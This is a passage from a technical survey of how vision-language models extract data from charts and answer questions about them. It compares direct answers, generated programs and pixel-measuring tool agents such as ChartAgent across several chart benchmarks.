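Berkane and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They made 1,000 new charts from World Bank data, with no printed values and about seven times as many data points per chart as ChartQA. These are the RMS F1 scores for a single attempt per chart:

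| Model | ChartQA charts | New World Bank charts |
|---|---|---|
| DePlot | 88.3 | 23.1 |
| TinyChart | 95.2 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.8 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-VL (235 billion parameters) | 91.4 | 52.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 87.8 |

TinyChart, which was trained on ChartQA's charts, scored highest on them, but its score fell by two-thirds on the new charts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score hardly fell. The ChartQA scores are hard to compare, partly because many of the benchmark's reference tables contain errors. Scores also varied widely by chart type. GPT-5.1 scored 67.9 on grouped bars and 29.5 on area charts, where the reader has to work out values from the edges of overlapping or stacked regions. Most errors were misread values or missing data points, and almost none were in the labels.

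Berkane and colleagues ran each of five models up to 20 times and took the median of each cell. This helped all five models, but the gains on the new charts ranged from 0.8 to 8.1 points. Taking the median can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time.

He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, tested the table's structure and values separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the rows and columns right for 194 of 200 ChartQA charts. They then drew 50 other charts twice, with and without printed values, and the model's average error was 1.3% with them and 7.2% without. An error of 7.2% on the wind chart's 52 TWh bar would be 3.7 TWh, nearly the whole difference between 2023 and 2024. The length of the table was not the problem, because asking for one value at a time still gave errors of 1.8% with printed values and 7.4% without.

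Special training still helps. He and colleagues taught a 7-billion-parameter model to read positions against the axes before they trained it to write whole tables. On 3,600 charts without printed values, its average error was 4.9% of the largest value in the chart, compared with 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.5% for GPT-4.1. Gemini was more accurate than this model on bar and line charts, but its error on radar charts was 28.0%.

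### Whether a separate table still helps

Today's general models can read charts directly, so a table is useful only if they reason better from it than from the image. A correct table seems to help many of them. *Format Matters* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on checking claims from scientific papers against either a chart or a correct table of the same data, and 11 did better with the table. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model scored 86.3 out of 100 with tables and 68.5 with charts. Two people who tried 50 of the claims did about equally well with both, scoring 94.0 with tables and 96.0 with charts. The task was to check claims rather than answer questions, and the tables did not have to be extracted from images.

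Extracted tables are less reliable. In *InterChart*, Iyengar, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro answer questions about groups of charts, reasoning step by step either from the images or from tables it had first extracted from them. With tables, its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 68.1% on synthetic charts but fell from 34.9% to 29.5% on pairs of real line charts. Iyengar and colleagues think that tables lose the way the real charts line up in time and meaning. Misread values are another possible cause, since unlabelled line charts are among the hardest to extract.

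Giving the model the image along with the table preserves colour and layout. Liu, Li and colleagues did this with DePlot's tables and also had a text-only model break each question into simpler ones. With this method, the accuracy of Gemini Pro Vision, a 2023 model, rose from 62.3% to 66.6% on ChartQA's human-written questions. They also tested the system with parts removed, and report that the results confirmed that tables and images complement each other.

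Small models can also answer more accurately when they read the chart and work out the answer in separate steps, even if they don't produce a full table. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, wrote questions about ChartQA charts that each required adding, subtracting or comparing two values. Five small open models first read the two values from the image, then answered from those values without the image. This raised accuracy by 11.6 to 25.0 percentage points over answering directly. Qwen3.5 rose from 65.6% to 90.6%. Often, a model could do each step separately but failed when it had to do both at once. Unlike DePlot, the models were given the question before they read the chart, so they copied only the values they needed.

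The gain doesn't carry over to every kind of question. On the original ChartQA test, the researchers had Qwen3.5 write down its evidence and calculations before each answer, with the image still available. This corrected 131 wrong answers but made 513 right ones wrong, and accuracy fell from 86.7% to 71.4%.

None of these experiments included the strongest models of 2026, which have less to gain. On *HakushoBench* (2026), a set of questions about charts and tables in Japanese government reports, Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.9% directly from the images, so a perfect table could add at most about six points. GPT-5.1 scored 67.9% on the same questions, so it could gain much more from an accurate table.

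## Models that write the chart's values into their own program

A single vision-language model can read the values from a chart image and write the program, two jobs that DePlot split between two models. The model types the values into the code as literals, which are numbers or labels spelled out in the program itself, such as the 48 in `output_2023 = 48`.

### Reading and coding in one step

Because the model receives the question and the image together, it can use details that a table leaves out. Suppose the 2022 bar in the wind chart is grey, and the question asks how far the grey bar falls short of the tallest one. The model can write:

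```python
grey = 44
tallest = 52
answer = tallest - grey
```

If the 2024 bar is grey instead, the first line becomes `grey = 52` and the answer is 0. With $c$ for the chart, $q$ for the question and $g$ for the model, the process is

$$p = g(c, q), \qquad \text{answer} = \text{run}(p).$$

The program $p$ depends on the chart itself, so two charts with the same data but different colours can lead to different programs.

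This approach requires one model to be good at both reading charts and writing programs. The source of a number is also hard to tell, because a 44 in the code looks the same whether the model copied it from a printed label, estimated it from the axis or made it up.

### How TinyChart learned to write programs

TinyChart has 3 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Codex, so it could not follow a few worked examples in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues instead trained it on 140,584 pairs from two sources.

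Templates produced 119,281 of the pairs. The researchers took 40 question templates from PlotQA, covering common operations such as sums, averages and maximums, and wrote a Python solution for each by hand. Software then filled the blanks in the question and the code with entries from a chart's data table. Rules removed combinations that were wrong or made no sense.

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, wrote the other 21,303 programs, for questions from ChartQA's training set. It couldn't see images, so it received each chart's data table along with the title, the chart type and estimated colours. The prompt allowed only assignment statements, which store a result under a name, and ruled out loops and if-branches to reduce syntax errors. For the total output of all years above 45 TWh, a program in this style could be:

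```python
# Store the output of every year in Y
Y = [40, 44, 48, 52]
# Mark the years with more than 45 TWh
Greater = np.greater(Y, 45)
# Find their positions in the list
Indices = np.where(Greater)[0]
# Keep only those values
Y = np.array(Y)[Indices]
# Add them up
Answer = np.sum(Y)
```

The functions that start with `np` come from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The program outputs 100.

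Zhang and colleagues ran every GPT-3.5 program and kept only those that finished and matched ChartQA's answer. ChartQA's training set has 28,299 questions, so if they tried all of them, about a quarter of the programs failed this check. A program that reached the right answer by incorrect steps would have passed.

In both sources, the values in the code came from the data table, so the training programs always contained exact numbers, even for charts that don't print them. When asked to write out whole tables, TinyChart copied printed values well but struggled on a chart without them. Its guesses seemed to follow the neighbouring points more than the axis.

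About a tenth of the 1.36 million training examples were programs. The rest included direct answers, summaries and tables, so the same model can answer a question directly or write a program, depending on the instruction. A program takes more computation to generate because the training programs average 120 tokens, while a direct answer is usually a few tokens long.

### What the programs gained

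Zhang and colleagues tested four ways of answering ChartQA's 2,500 test questions. They counted 761 of these as calculation questions because each contains a word or phrase from a short list, such as "sum", "average", "differ", "fewer" or "tallest". The table shows relaxed accuracy in per cent.

| How TinyChart answered | All questions | Calculation (761) | Other (1,739) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 76.36 | 56.64 | 84.99 |
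| Program | 80.84 | 78.98 | 81.66 |
| Keyword routing | 83.60 | 80.42 | 84.99 |
| Better of the two answers | 89.12 | – | – |

On the calculation questions, the model got 170 more right by writing programs than by answering directly. It used the same image both ways, so it probably read the values about equally well and the gap probably comes from the steps after reading. But the comparison doesn't include chain of thought, so it can't show how much of the gain came from writing out the steps and how much from running them in an interpreter.

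Other evidence also suggests that arithmetic was a large part of the problem. *ChartMoE* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) scored TinyChart again with wider error margins. On ChartQA's human-written questions, widening the margin from 5% to 20% raised the accuracy of direct answers from 58.72% to 67.04%, but that of programs only from 70.24% to 72.40%. Many of the wrong direct answers were therefore near misses, as one would expect if the model read roughly the right values and then made small arithmetic errors. Wrong answers from programs were rarely close, which suggests a badly misread value or the wrong operation.

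On the other 1,739 questions, programs got 58 fewer right than direct answers. Most of these questions need little calculation, so a program mainly adds chances for error. The same pattern holds on the simpler, machine-written half of ChartQA, where TinyChart got 94.88% of questions right directly and 90.72% with programs under the new scoring.

Keyword routing aims to combine the strengths of programs and direct answers. If a question contains a word on the list, the model writes a program, and otherwise it answers directly. If the program has a syntax error, the model falls back on a direct answer. Programs alone got 601 calculation questions right and routing got 612, so the fallback added 11 correct answers.

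The list only roughly identifies the questions that need calculation. It leaves out "total", so "What is the total output of all four years?" would get a direct answer, while a plain look-up would get a program because the list includes "what is the value". The same list decides which questions count as calculation in the table, so the 761 are a rough sample of the questions that need arithmetic.

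The last row is a ceiling that no real system can reach this way, because it takes the correct answer to know which of the two to pick. It does show how differently the two styles fail. Let $D$ be the set of questions that the model got right directly and $P$ the set that it got right with a program. Converting the percentages into numbers of questions gives

$$|D \cap P| = |D| + |P| - |D \cup P| = 1909 + 2021 - 2228 = 1702.$$

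The program alone was right on 319 questions, the direct answer alone on 207, and neither on 272. Routing got 2,090 right, 138 fewer than it would have by always choosing the correct answer when there was one. Later work has trained models to choose between the two methods themselves.

In 2024, TinyChart scored 83.60% on ChartQA, above the published scores of OpenAI's GPT-4V (78.50%) and Google's Gemini Ultra (80.80%). By 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 90.5% on ChartQA, and TinyChart's programs scored only 4.59% on ChartQAPro, which has more varied charts.

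### Why templates alone were not enough

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of the model with different sets of programs, at the lower resolution of 384 by 384 pixels. These are their scores on ChartQA in per cent:

| Programs in the training data | Direct answer | Program | Keyword routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.72 | – | – |
| Templates only | 71.12 | 55.44 | 73.00 |
| Templates and GPT-3.5 | 72.44 | 76.88 | 79.48 |

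After training on templates alone, the model was far worse at writing programs than at answering directly. The training set had more than 100,000 programs, but they solved only 40 kinds of question, and people ask about charts in many other ways. Even so, using programs for questions with calculation keywords and direct answers for the rest beat answering every question directly by about two points. Template programs were therefore already useful for those questions, and most of the failures were probably on others.

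The GPT-3.5 programs made up only 15% of the total, but adding them raised the score for program answers by 21 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the earlier weakness to the limited range of the templates, which seems right. But the new programs also had the advantage of answering ChartQA's own training questions, which resemble its test questions. No version was trained on GPT-3.5 programs alone, so the experiment can't show whether the templates were needed.

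With the same training data, raising the image resolution from 384 to 512 pixels per side also increased accuracy from 76.88% to 79.64% for program answers and from 72.44% to 74.08% for direct answers. Resolution doesn't affect how Python runs a program, so the gain in program answers must come from the model reading the chart better.

ChartMoE, an 8-billion-parameter chart model, also writes the variables and operations for Python to run. Programs raised its ChartQA score from 81.20% to 84.64%. All of the gain came from the human-written questions, where its score rose from 71.36% to 78.32%. On the machine-written half, it got one fewer question right. Xu and colleagues didn't use programs when they tested it on ChartBench because that benchmark mostly asks models to read values, with no calculation.

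### A second model that writes the code

The vision model doesn't have to write the program itself. In *Chart-based Reasoning*, Cărbune, Mansoor and colleagues (2024) trained ChartPaLI, a 5-billion-parameter model, to produce either an answer or a rationale, an explanation in ordinary language that contains the values and the arithmetic. The arithmetic was often wrong even when the values were right.

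One question asks for the total number of Macy's, Bloomingdale's and Bluemercury stores in 2019. The rationale has the correct numbers, 613, 55 and 171, but adds them up to 824 instead of 839. The model's direct answer was 832. Both answers are within the 5% margin that relaxed accuracy allows, so the metric does not detect this kind of mistake.

The remedy was a second step, used when the rationale contains a plus, minus, multiplication or division sign. PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, turns the rationale's arithmetic into code, guided by four worked examples, and an interpreter runs the code. PaLM 2-S doesn't receive the chart, so the rationale serves the same purpose as DePlot's table, except that ChartPaLI writes it for a specific question.

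This step raised the score on ChartQA from 77.28% to 80.80%. Accuracy on the human-written questions rose from 60.88% to 67.92%, and on the machine-written ones it stayed at 93.68%. Cărbune and colleagues think the machine-written questions need either no arithmetic or so little that the model already gets it right. Taking the most common result from five rationales raised accuracy on the human-written questions to 68.96%.

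The gain over direct answers probably came from running the arithmetic rather than from writing out the steps. A version of the model that wrote its rationale before its answer, without running any code, scored only 59.04% on the human-written questions. PaLM 2-S may also have contributed by repairing some faulty steps.

ChartPaLI's trigger is in some ways better than a list of keywords, because it depends on what the model wrote and not on how the question was phrased. A rationale for the total of four bars would contain plus signs whether or not the question said "sum". But the trigger can fire needlessly, since the hyphen in a label such as "50-69 years old" looks like a minus sign.

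Neither step corrects a misread chart. ChartPaLI had particular trouble with colours because its training rationales came from tables that didn't include them. GPT-3.5 was given estimated colours when it wrote TinyChart's programs, with a warning in the prompt that they might not match the question.

### Training general models to write programs

Since 2025, researchers have mostly started from general vision-language models and trained them with reinforcement learning. The model tries many answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that earn a higher score, called a reward. The choice of reward therefore determines what the model learns to get right.

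TinyChart's filter checked only the final answer. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Programmability*, also checked the values. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, to type a chart's values into a data frame, which is a table held in Python, and then calculate with it. The training charts came with the code that had drawn them, so the true data were available. The reward for each attempt was

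$$R = w_{\text{acc}}\,r_{\text{acc}} + w_{\text{data}}\,r_{\text{data}} + w_{\text{dec}}\,r_{\text{dec}} + w_{\text{form}}\,r_{\text{form}}.$$

The weights $w$ set how much each part counts. $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{data}}$ compares the data frame with the true table, $r_{\text{dec}}$ rewards a sensible choice between code and direct reading, and $r_{\text{form}}$ covers the format. $r_{\text{data}}$ is meant to stop the model from writing a well-formed program with invented numbers. If the reward depended only on the answer, a model that misread two bars but got their difference right would get the full reward.

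A model can also write code partway through its reasoning and continue once it has the output. In *CharTool*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL to do this, with one tool that runs calculations and another that crops the image. Training began with about 9,000 worked demonstrations. As with the GPT-3.5 programs for TinyChart, they kept a demonstration only if its code ran and its final answer was correct.

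In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, a correct answer earned 1 point, the right format earned 0.1, and using a tool earned another 0.2, but only if the answer was correct. The tool bonus pushes the model towards writing code even for questions it could answer without code.

The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model with different sets of tools to see what each tool added. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The ReachQA and CharXiv figures are for reasoning questions. ReachQA is a benchmark of synthetic charts.

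| Version of the 3-billion-parameter model | ChartBench (numerical questions) | ReachQA | CharXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.10 | 26.80 | 31.30 |
| Reinforcement learning, no tools | – | 26.70 | 36.00 |
| Code tool only | 45.52 | 35.60 | 40.20 |
| Code and cropping tools | 51.71 | 36.70 | 41.40 |

The second row is the fairest comparison because training alone improved the model on CharXiv. Relative to that row, the code tool added about nine points on ReachQA and four on CharXiv. On ChartBench, where most charts have no printed values, the version with only a code tool did worse than the untrained model. Adding cropping more than made up the loss, which suggests that the main difficulty there was reading the values.

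The finished model also used the code tool more when charts were simple and questions involved arithmetic. Calculations made up 60% of its tool calls on ChartQA but 18% on CharXiv's reasoning questions, whose charts have more complicated layouts.

On ChartQA, the 7-billion-parameter version's score rose only from 84.72% to 86.76%. The untrained Qwen model scored slightly higher than TinyChart had with routing.

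*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that returns to templates. It uses a fixed library of hand-written program templates and needs only unlabelled images. One model describes each chart as a structured list of categories, printed values, numerical values and axis ticks, and the templates use this description to build training questions for a second model. TinyChart's templates took their numbers from true data tables, but these take them from a model's reading of the image, so a misreading that the method's checks missed would end up in the training data.

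### Prompting without training

Asking a general model for a program takes fewer resources than training a model to write one. When Masry and colleagues introduced ChartQAPro in 2025, they prompted each model in three ways. The table shows overall accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.67 | 41.68 | 40.48 |
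| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 42.96 | 45.97 | 44.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.85 | 53.66 | 51.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.58 | 55.81 | 48.05 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 35.59 | 37.17 | 18.86 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 35.67 | 31.99 | 23.88 |

The four commercial models scored higher with programs than with direct answers, and highest with a chain of thought. Question type explains part of the gap between chain of thought and programs. On multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a letter, GPT-4o scored 61.68% with a chain of thought and 42.99% with programs. Only 214 of the 1,948 questions are multiple-choice, but they account for the entire overall gap for both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

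All four commercial models scored higher with programs than with a chain of thought on hypothetical questions, which add an assumption to the chart, such as a trend that continues. GPT-4o scored 44.43% with programs and 30.83% with a chain of thought. There were only 98 of these questions, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Such an assumption often leads to a calculation, and programs are better suited to calculating than to choosing between multiple-choice options.

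The two open models in the table lost a lot of accuracy when they had to write programs, partly because some of their code didn't run. Small models can also lose accuracy when they write their steps in words. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering lowered ChartQA accuracy from 83.44% to 79.23% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 86.25% to 82.33% for InternVL3.5-4B.

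Qu and Zhang (2026), in *From Data to Insights*, prompted small models to summarise charts. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote each chart's values into a Python dictionary. The result was invalid code often enough that they needed a backup, GPT-4o mini, to convert it. A separate coding model wrote a program to calculate statistics such as the total, minimum and maximum, and a vision-language model wrote the summary from the chart and these results.

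On charts from the Pew Research Center, all four small models tested wrote summaries that overlapped less with the wording of the reference texts than when they summarised the chart directly. Results on the other measures and charts were mixed. Word overlap is a poor measure of whether the numbers are right, so this is weak evidence about chart questions. The invalid dictionaries are stronger evidence, because a program with the chart's values written into it can't run if the dictionary holding them is invalid.

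## Programs that inspect and measure the image

A program with the chart's values typed into it never touches the picture. But a program can also take the image as an input and get its numbers from the pixels when it runs. With $c$ for the chart, $q$ for the question and $g$ for the model that writes the program $p$, the simplest version is

$$p = g(q), \qquad \text{answer} = \text{run}(p, c).$$

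Here the model writes its code from the question alone, and the code does the looking. The idea comes from research on photographs.

### Programs that call vision models

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, a system built around GPT-3, a text-only language model. GPT-3 receives an instruction and some worked examples, and writes a short program in which each line calls one of 20 modules. Some modules are vision models that find an object or answer a simple question about an image. Others are ordinary code that crops a region or counts boxes. For example, to answer whether a small truck is to the left or right of some people wearing helmets, the program locates the people, crops the image to one side of them and checks whether the truck is in the crop.

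Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, had Codex write programs in ordinary Python instead of a special set of commands. Codex received a description of each function it could call, but not the image. In one example, the question is how many muffins each child in a photo can have if the split is fair. The program calls a detector, which finds eight muffins and two children, and Python divides eight by two.

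The gains in accuracy were small. On a sample from GQA, a set of questions about photographs, VisProg scored 50.5%, compared with 47.8% for the question-answering model it used as a module. It needed a vote over five runs to reach that score. ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, compared with 44.7% for its own question-answering module, while the best model trained on GQA in the same comparison reached 72.1%. Gupta and Kembhavi checked about 100 of VisProg's GQA answers and found that the most common cause of error was a wrong program, which affected 16% of the answers.

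Neither system had a module for reading an axis. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *VProChart*, adapted the approach to charts. A text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, writes the program, and a small chart model with 311 million parameters supplies the values. The program has two operators. `ASK` passes the whole question to the chart model, for questions that need no reasoning. `SUBSTEP` passes on a smaller question, so that the program can combine several answers. For the invented wind chart, the difference between 2024 and 2023 would look like this:

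```python
output_2024 = SUBSTEP("What is the output in 2024?")
output_2023 = SUBSTEP("What is the output in 2023?")
answer = output_2024 - output_2023
```

Unlike DePlot, the chart model has to find only the two values the program needs. Adding programs raised its score from 48.1% to 57.4% on ChartQA's human-written questions, but only from 87.4% to 88.0% on the machine-written questions, which need little reasoning.

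Huang and colleagues also replaced it with four other chart models, and programs raised their scores on the human-written questions by 5.8 to 8.4 points. Two of these comparisons are unreliable because the two versions of ChartInstruct scored only 22.5% and 37.4% without programs in the researchers' own runs, while their main comparison lists them at 45.5% and 50.1%. Even with programs, both models scored below those listed figures.

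A `SUBSTEP` call still returns a model's estimate. If the wind chart has no printed values, the chart model estimates the height of the 2024 bar without measuring it, as any vision-language model would. A program can measure the bar and return a more accurate value.

### Measuring a bar in pixels

A digital image is a grid of pixels, with rows numbered from the top down. Suppose the wind chart has a vertical axis from 0 to 60 TWh, and a program has found three rows:

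- The tick labelled 0 is at row 420.
- The tick labelled 60 is at row 60.
- The top of the 2024 bar is at row 108.

The two ticks are 360 rows apart, and the bar is 420 − 108 = 312 rows tall. It therefore reaches 312/360 of the way up, and 312/360 × 60 = 52 TWh. This is linear interpolation. For ticks at rows $r_a$ and $r_b$ with values $v_a$ and $v_b$, a point at row $r$ has the value

$$v = v_a + \frac{r_a - r}{r_a - r_b}\,(v_b - v_a).$$

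A program can find the top of the bar by going down one column of pixels until the colour changes. Here the bars are a known shade of blue:

```python
import numpy as np
from PIL import Image

pixels = np.array(Image.open("wind.png").convert("RGB"))
column = pixels[:, 350]  # a column through the 2024 bar
blue = np.abs(column - [31, 119, 180]).sum(axis=1) < 30
top = np.where(blue)[0][0]  # first blue row: 108
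print((420 - top) / (420 - 60) * 60)  # 52.0
```

One pixel on this axis is worth 0.17 TWh, about 0.3% of the bar's value, so a small error in locating the top of the bar has little effect on a single reading, though it matters more when the program subtracts one bar from another. Errors in reading the axis are more serious. If text recognition turns the label 60 into 50, the program returns 43.3 TWh for this bar, and its readings for all the other bars are also a sixth too low.

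It also helps to use ticks that are far apart. If the program places the upper tick one row too low, the result is 52.1 with the ticks for 0 and 60, but 52.9 with the ticks for 0 and 10. Those two ticks are only 60 rows apart, so the program has to extrapolate to more than five times that distance, which magnifies the error.

The formula changes on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Suppose the tick at row 420 is 10 and the tick at row 60 is 1,000. A point at row 240 is exactly halfway between them. The linear formula gives 505, but the correct value is 100, which is ten times the lower tick and a tenth of the upper one. The program has to interpolate between the logarithms of the ticks, which is the same as calculating

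$$v = v_a \left(\frac{v_b}{v_a}\right)^{\frac{r_a - r}{r_a - r_b}}.$$

For row 240 the exponent is 0.5, so $v = 10 \times 100^{0.5} = 100$. A one-pixel error now changes the value by about 1.3% anywhere on the axis. A three-pixel error is within the 5% margin of relaxed accuracy, and a four-pixel error is just outside it.

Pie charts have no axis, so a program can measure a slice by counting its pixels. If the slice covers 9,000 of the pie's 36,000 pixels, its share is 25%.

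### How ChartAgent works

The hard part of the calculation above is finding the right rows, which means locating the axis labels, the legend and the bar that the question is about. ChartAgent gives GPT-4o Python functions that Kaur and colleagues wrote for these tasks.

The system first has GPT-4o list the chart's type, title, legend and axis labels, and note whether its values are printed. If they are, or if the question doesn't call for exact numbers, GPT-4o answers directly. On a sample of charts, it made no mistakes in identifying which ones had printed values.

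For other charts, GPT-4o works in rounds, up to a maximum of 15. In each round it writes down what to do next, runs one tool in a Python notebook and gets the output back. The prompt contains one or two complete worked solutions for the same type of chart, if there are any. To measure one bar in a grouped bar chart, it might use the tools in this order:

1. One tool finds the legend and numbers its entries, and another returns the exact colour of the entry that the question names.
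2. A cleaning tool removes the title and the legend from the image, so that they don't confuse the later steps.
3. The bar tool divides the image into regions with Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, and picks the bar with the right colour and axis label.
4. The axis tool reads the tick labels with text-recognition software and records their pixel positions.
5. The height tool converts the bar's edges into a value by interpolation.

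Other tools count the pixels in a pie slice, find the median line in a box plot or follow the edge of a line or area. ViperGPT writes its whole program before any of it runs, but ChartAgent writes each step after the results of the earlier ones. With $o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}$ for those results, the code for step $t$ is

$$p_t = g(c, q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}).$$

Many of the tools return a picture along with their numbers, such as the chart with the selected bar outlined or the pie slices coloured in, so GPT-4o can check its own measurements. If the outline is around the wrong bar, or the height comes out negative, GPT-4o can change a setting or try another tool. If several attempts fail, it stops using the tools and answers directly from the image.

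### What measuring gained

These are the accuracies in per cent for GPT-4o alone and for ChartAgent, which uses the same version of GPT-4o:

| Charts | GPT-4o | ChartAgent |
|---|---|---|
| ChartBench, annotated | 94.33 | 94.33 |
| ChartBench, unannotated | 36.15 | 60.81 |
| ChartBench, all | 54.53 | 71.39 |
| ChartX, annotated | 84.84 | 84.84 |
| ChartX, unannotated | 39.44 | 44.16 |
| ChartX, all | 56.86 | 59.69 |

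The scores on annotated charts are identical because ChartAgent passes those charts to GPT-4o. All the gain comes from unannotated charts, and it varies widely by chart type. The next table shows some of the chart types in ChartBench, with 100 questions each.

| Unannotated chart type | GPT-4o | ChartAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Ring chart | 32 | 94 |
| Box plot, horizontal | 20 | 89 |
| Stacked bars, horizontal | 10 | 82 |
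| Pie chart with sectors | 34 | 80 |
| Single line | 75 | 81 |
| Pie chart with several rings | 3 | 18 |
| Grouped 3D bars | 20 | 20 |
| Radar chart, single series | 6 | 6 |

Measuring helped most on charts that show a value as the length or area of a clearly bounded shape. To read one segment of a stacked bar, for instance, the model has to locate both ends, and neither may be near a labelled tick. Scores on all three kinds of radar chart and both kinds of 3D bar chart were identical to GPT-4o's, which suggests that GPT-4o ended up answering those questions itself.

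ChartAgent's overall gain of 2.83 points on ChartX is about 33 of 1,152 questions, and it combines large gains and losses on different chart types. Accuracy rose from 44% to 70% on bubble charts and from 45% to 66% on treemaps, but fell from 78% to 50% on candlestick charts, which show price ranges. The library has no tool made for candlesticks. Kaur and colleagues consider ChartX much harder in general. Legends often cover the bars, some charts have three or more vertical axes, and gridlines can be the same colour as the shape a tool has to outline. Some questions also require measuring every bar, such as how many countries exceed a given level of emissions.

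GPT-4o was also run in the same kind of loop without the chart-specific tools, to test whether they were necessary. It scored 38.84% on ChartBench with no tools and 41.35% with tools for cropping and zooming. Both scores are well below the 54.53% it reached with a single prompt, so the loop lowered accuracy when it had no useful tools. On numerical questions about unannotated charts, GPT-4o alone got about 32% right. In the loop, it scored 19.46% without tools, 20.50% with cropping and zooming, and 58.29% with the chart tools. Enlarging a bar doesn't give its value if the model still has to judge the height by eye.

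The chart tools also helped other models on the same kind of question. GPT-4o mini gained 23.9 points, Claude 3 Haiku 28.4 and the open model Pixtral 12.2.

Without any chart tools, OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, scored 83.39% on ChartBench and 78.82% on ChartX, well ahead of ChartAgent on both. Kaur and colleagues suspect that the public test questions were in o3's training data, partly because it sometimes gave a correct answer after incorrect steps, or gave decimals that a person could hardly have read off the chart. They therefore wrote 125 new questions. ChartAgent got 85.19% of them right, GPT-5 74.71% and o3 62.93%. ChartAgent's average error was 3.42%, and GPT-5's was 24.09%.

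The new test is weak evidence that questions leaked, though. GPT-4o's training data predates both benchmarks, yet its score fell even further than o3's, from 54.53% on ChartBench to 22.02% on the new test. The new questions must be harder for models that read charts by eye. But ChartAgent's score rose by 14 points, so the set probably contains many charts that its tools measure well. The results do show that good measuring tools could lift a 2024 model above GPT-5 on suitable charts.

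### Recovery, fallback and failure

Kaur and colleagues read 30 of ChartAgent's runs on ChartBench. In half of them, the tools returned correct output the first time. In the other half, GPT-4o detected a problem and retried, and about 70% of those runs ended with the right answer. The other 15% of all runs had an uncorrected tool error. Because only 15 runs needed a recovery, the true recovery rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 87%.

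The sample also seems to have a lower error rate than the system as a whole, which got 28.6% of ChartBench wrong. Some of the errors missing from the sample may be cases where the picture looked fine to GPT-4o but the number was wrong. Inspection works well for catching an outline around the wrong bar, but when an outline stops a few pixels short of the correct bar's top, the gap is hard to see.

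In a second sample of 30 runs, all on numerical questions about unannotated charts, ChartAgent fell back on a direct answer in fewer than 10%. The usual triggers were a negative bar height, text recognition that found no legend or axis labels, and tools that couldn't find the edge of a line. A program can detect all of these failures without knowing the correct answer.

Most of the wrong answers came from tools that misread the picture:

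- Dark shapes cover the axis or legend text, or the text is white on bright yellow, so the software can't read it.
- The legend hides part of the bar in question.
- The median line of a box plot has the same colour as the box.
- An axis line runs into a bar, and the tool outlines the two together.
- Several lines or filled areas lie on top of one another.
- A 3D chart distorts the axis, or the chart has several vertical axes with different scales.

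GPT-4o's own reasoning caused the rest. It sometimes measured the area of a shape when it needed the height, or mistook a stacked area chart for one with overlapping areas, which changes what has to be subtracted. It also multiplied a reading of 160 by 1,000 because the axis was labeled "in thousands", when the reference answer was 160. In one chart, "Netflix" labeled both a category and one of its parts, and the model picked the wrong one. Some questions were unclear. For example, a question about a pie chart with several rings may not specify which total a percentage refers to.

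### The cost of running programs, and learning from them instead

ChartAgent took about 125 seconds per question, compared with about 12 seconds for GPT-4o with a chain of thought. Running it on 4,952 questions cost around $2,000, or 40 cents each. Kaur and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4o mini would cut the cost to 2.5 cents per question, and that dropping some of the pictures made for inspection would save time.

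Hu, Stretcu and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Program Distillation*, looked for a way to keep the benefits of visual programs without running them for every question. They had noticed that programs in the style of ViperGPT leave out necessary steps, add pointless ones and can't recover when a vision model returns a wrong result. So they used the programs only to produce training data:

1. PaLM 2, a Google language model, writes five different programs for a question with a known answer.
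2. An interpreter runs all five and records every call to a vision model and its result.
3. The researchers' software keeps one program that gave the right answer. If none did, the question stays in the training data with its answer alone.
4. PaLM 2 rewrites the recorded steps as a short explanation in ordinary language.

A vision-language model then learns to produce the answer and the explanation. For example, when asked about yellow buses, it can write out each bus's position, check its colour and give the count, all in text and without calling a detector.

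On 300 sample questions, writing a program took 4.7 seconds on average and running it took 4.2, or 8.9 seconds in total. The trained model, with 55 billion parameters, answered in 0.8 seconds on the same hardware. It was also more accurate than the programs on all four sets of questions in a direct comparison. This is probably because the training data had known answers, so the model learned only from programs that had answered correctly. But as with TinyChart's training programs, this filter also keeps programs that were right by luck.

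For charts, this approach loses some of the benefits of programs because the trained model no longer runs code. It again does arithmetic by generating text, and it estimates positions instead of measuring them with a tool. Hu and colleagues worked mainly with photographs, where questions tend to involve counting a few objects or comparing positions, which requires less precision than reading a bar's height to within 5%.

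### General models with a Python tool

By 2025, general models could write and run their own measuring code without a library like ChartAgent's. The Python environment usually holds the image as a variable, along with standard image-processing packages. A model can then crop the axis, pick out a colour, find the top of a bar and interpolate, as in the code for the wind chart above. It can also check its readings by redrawing the chart from them.

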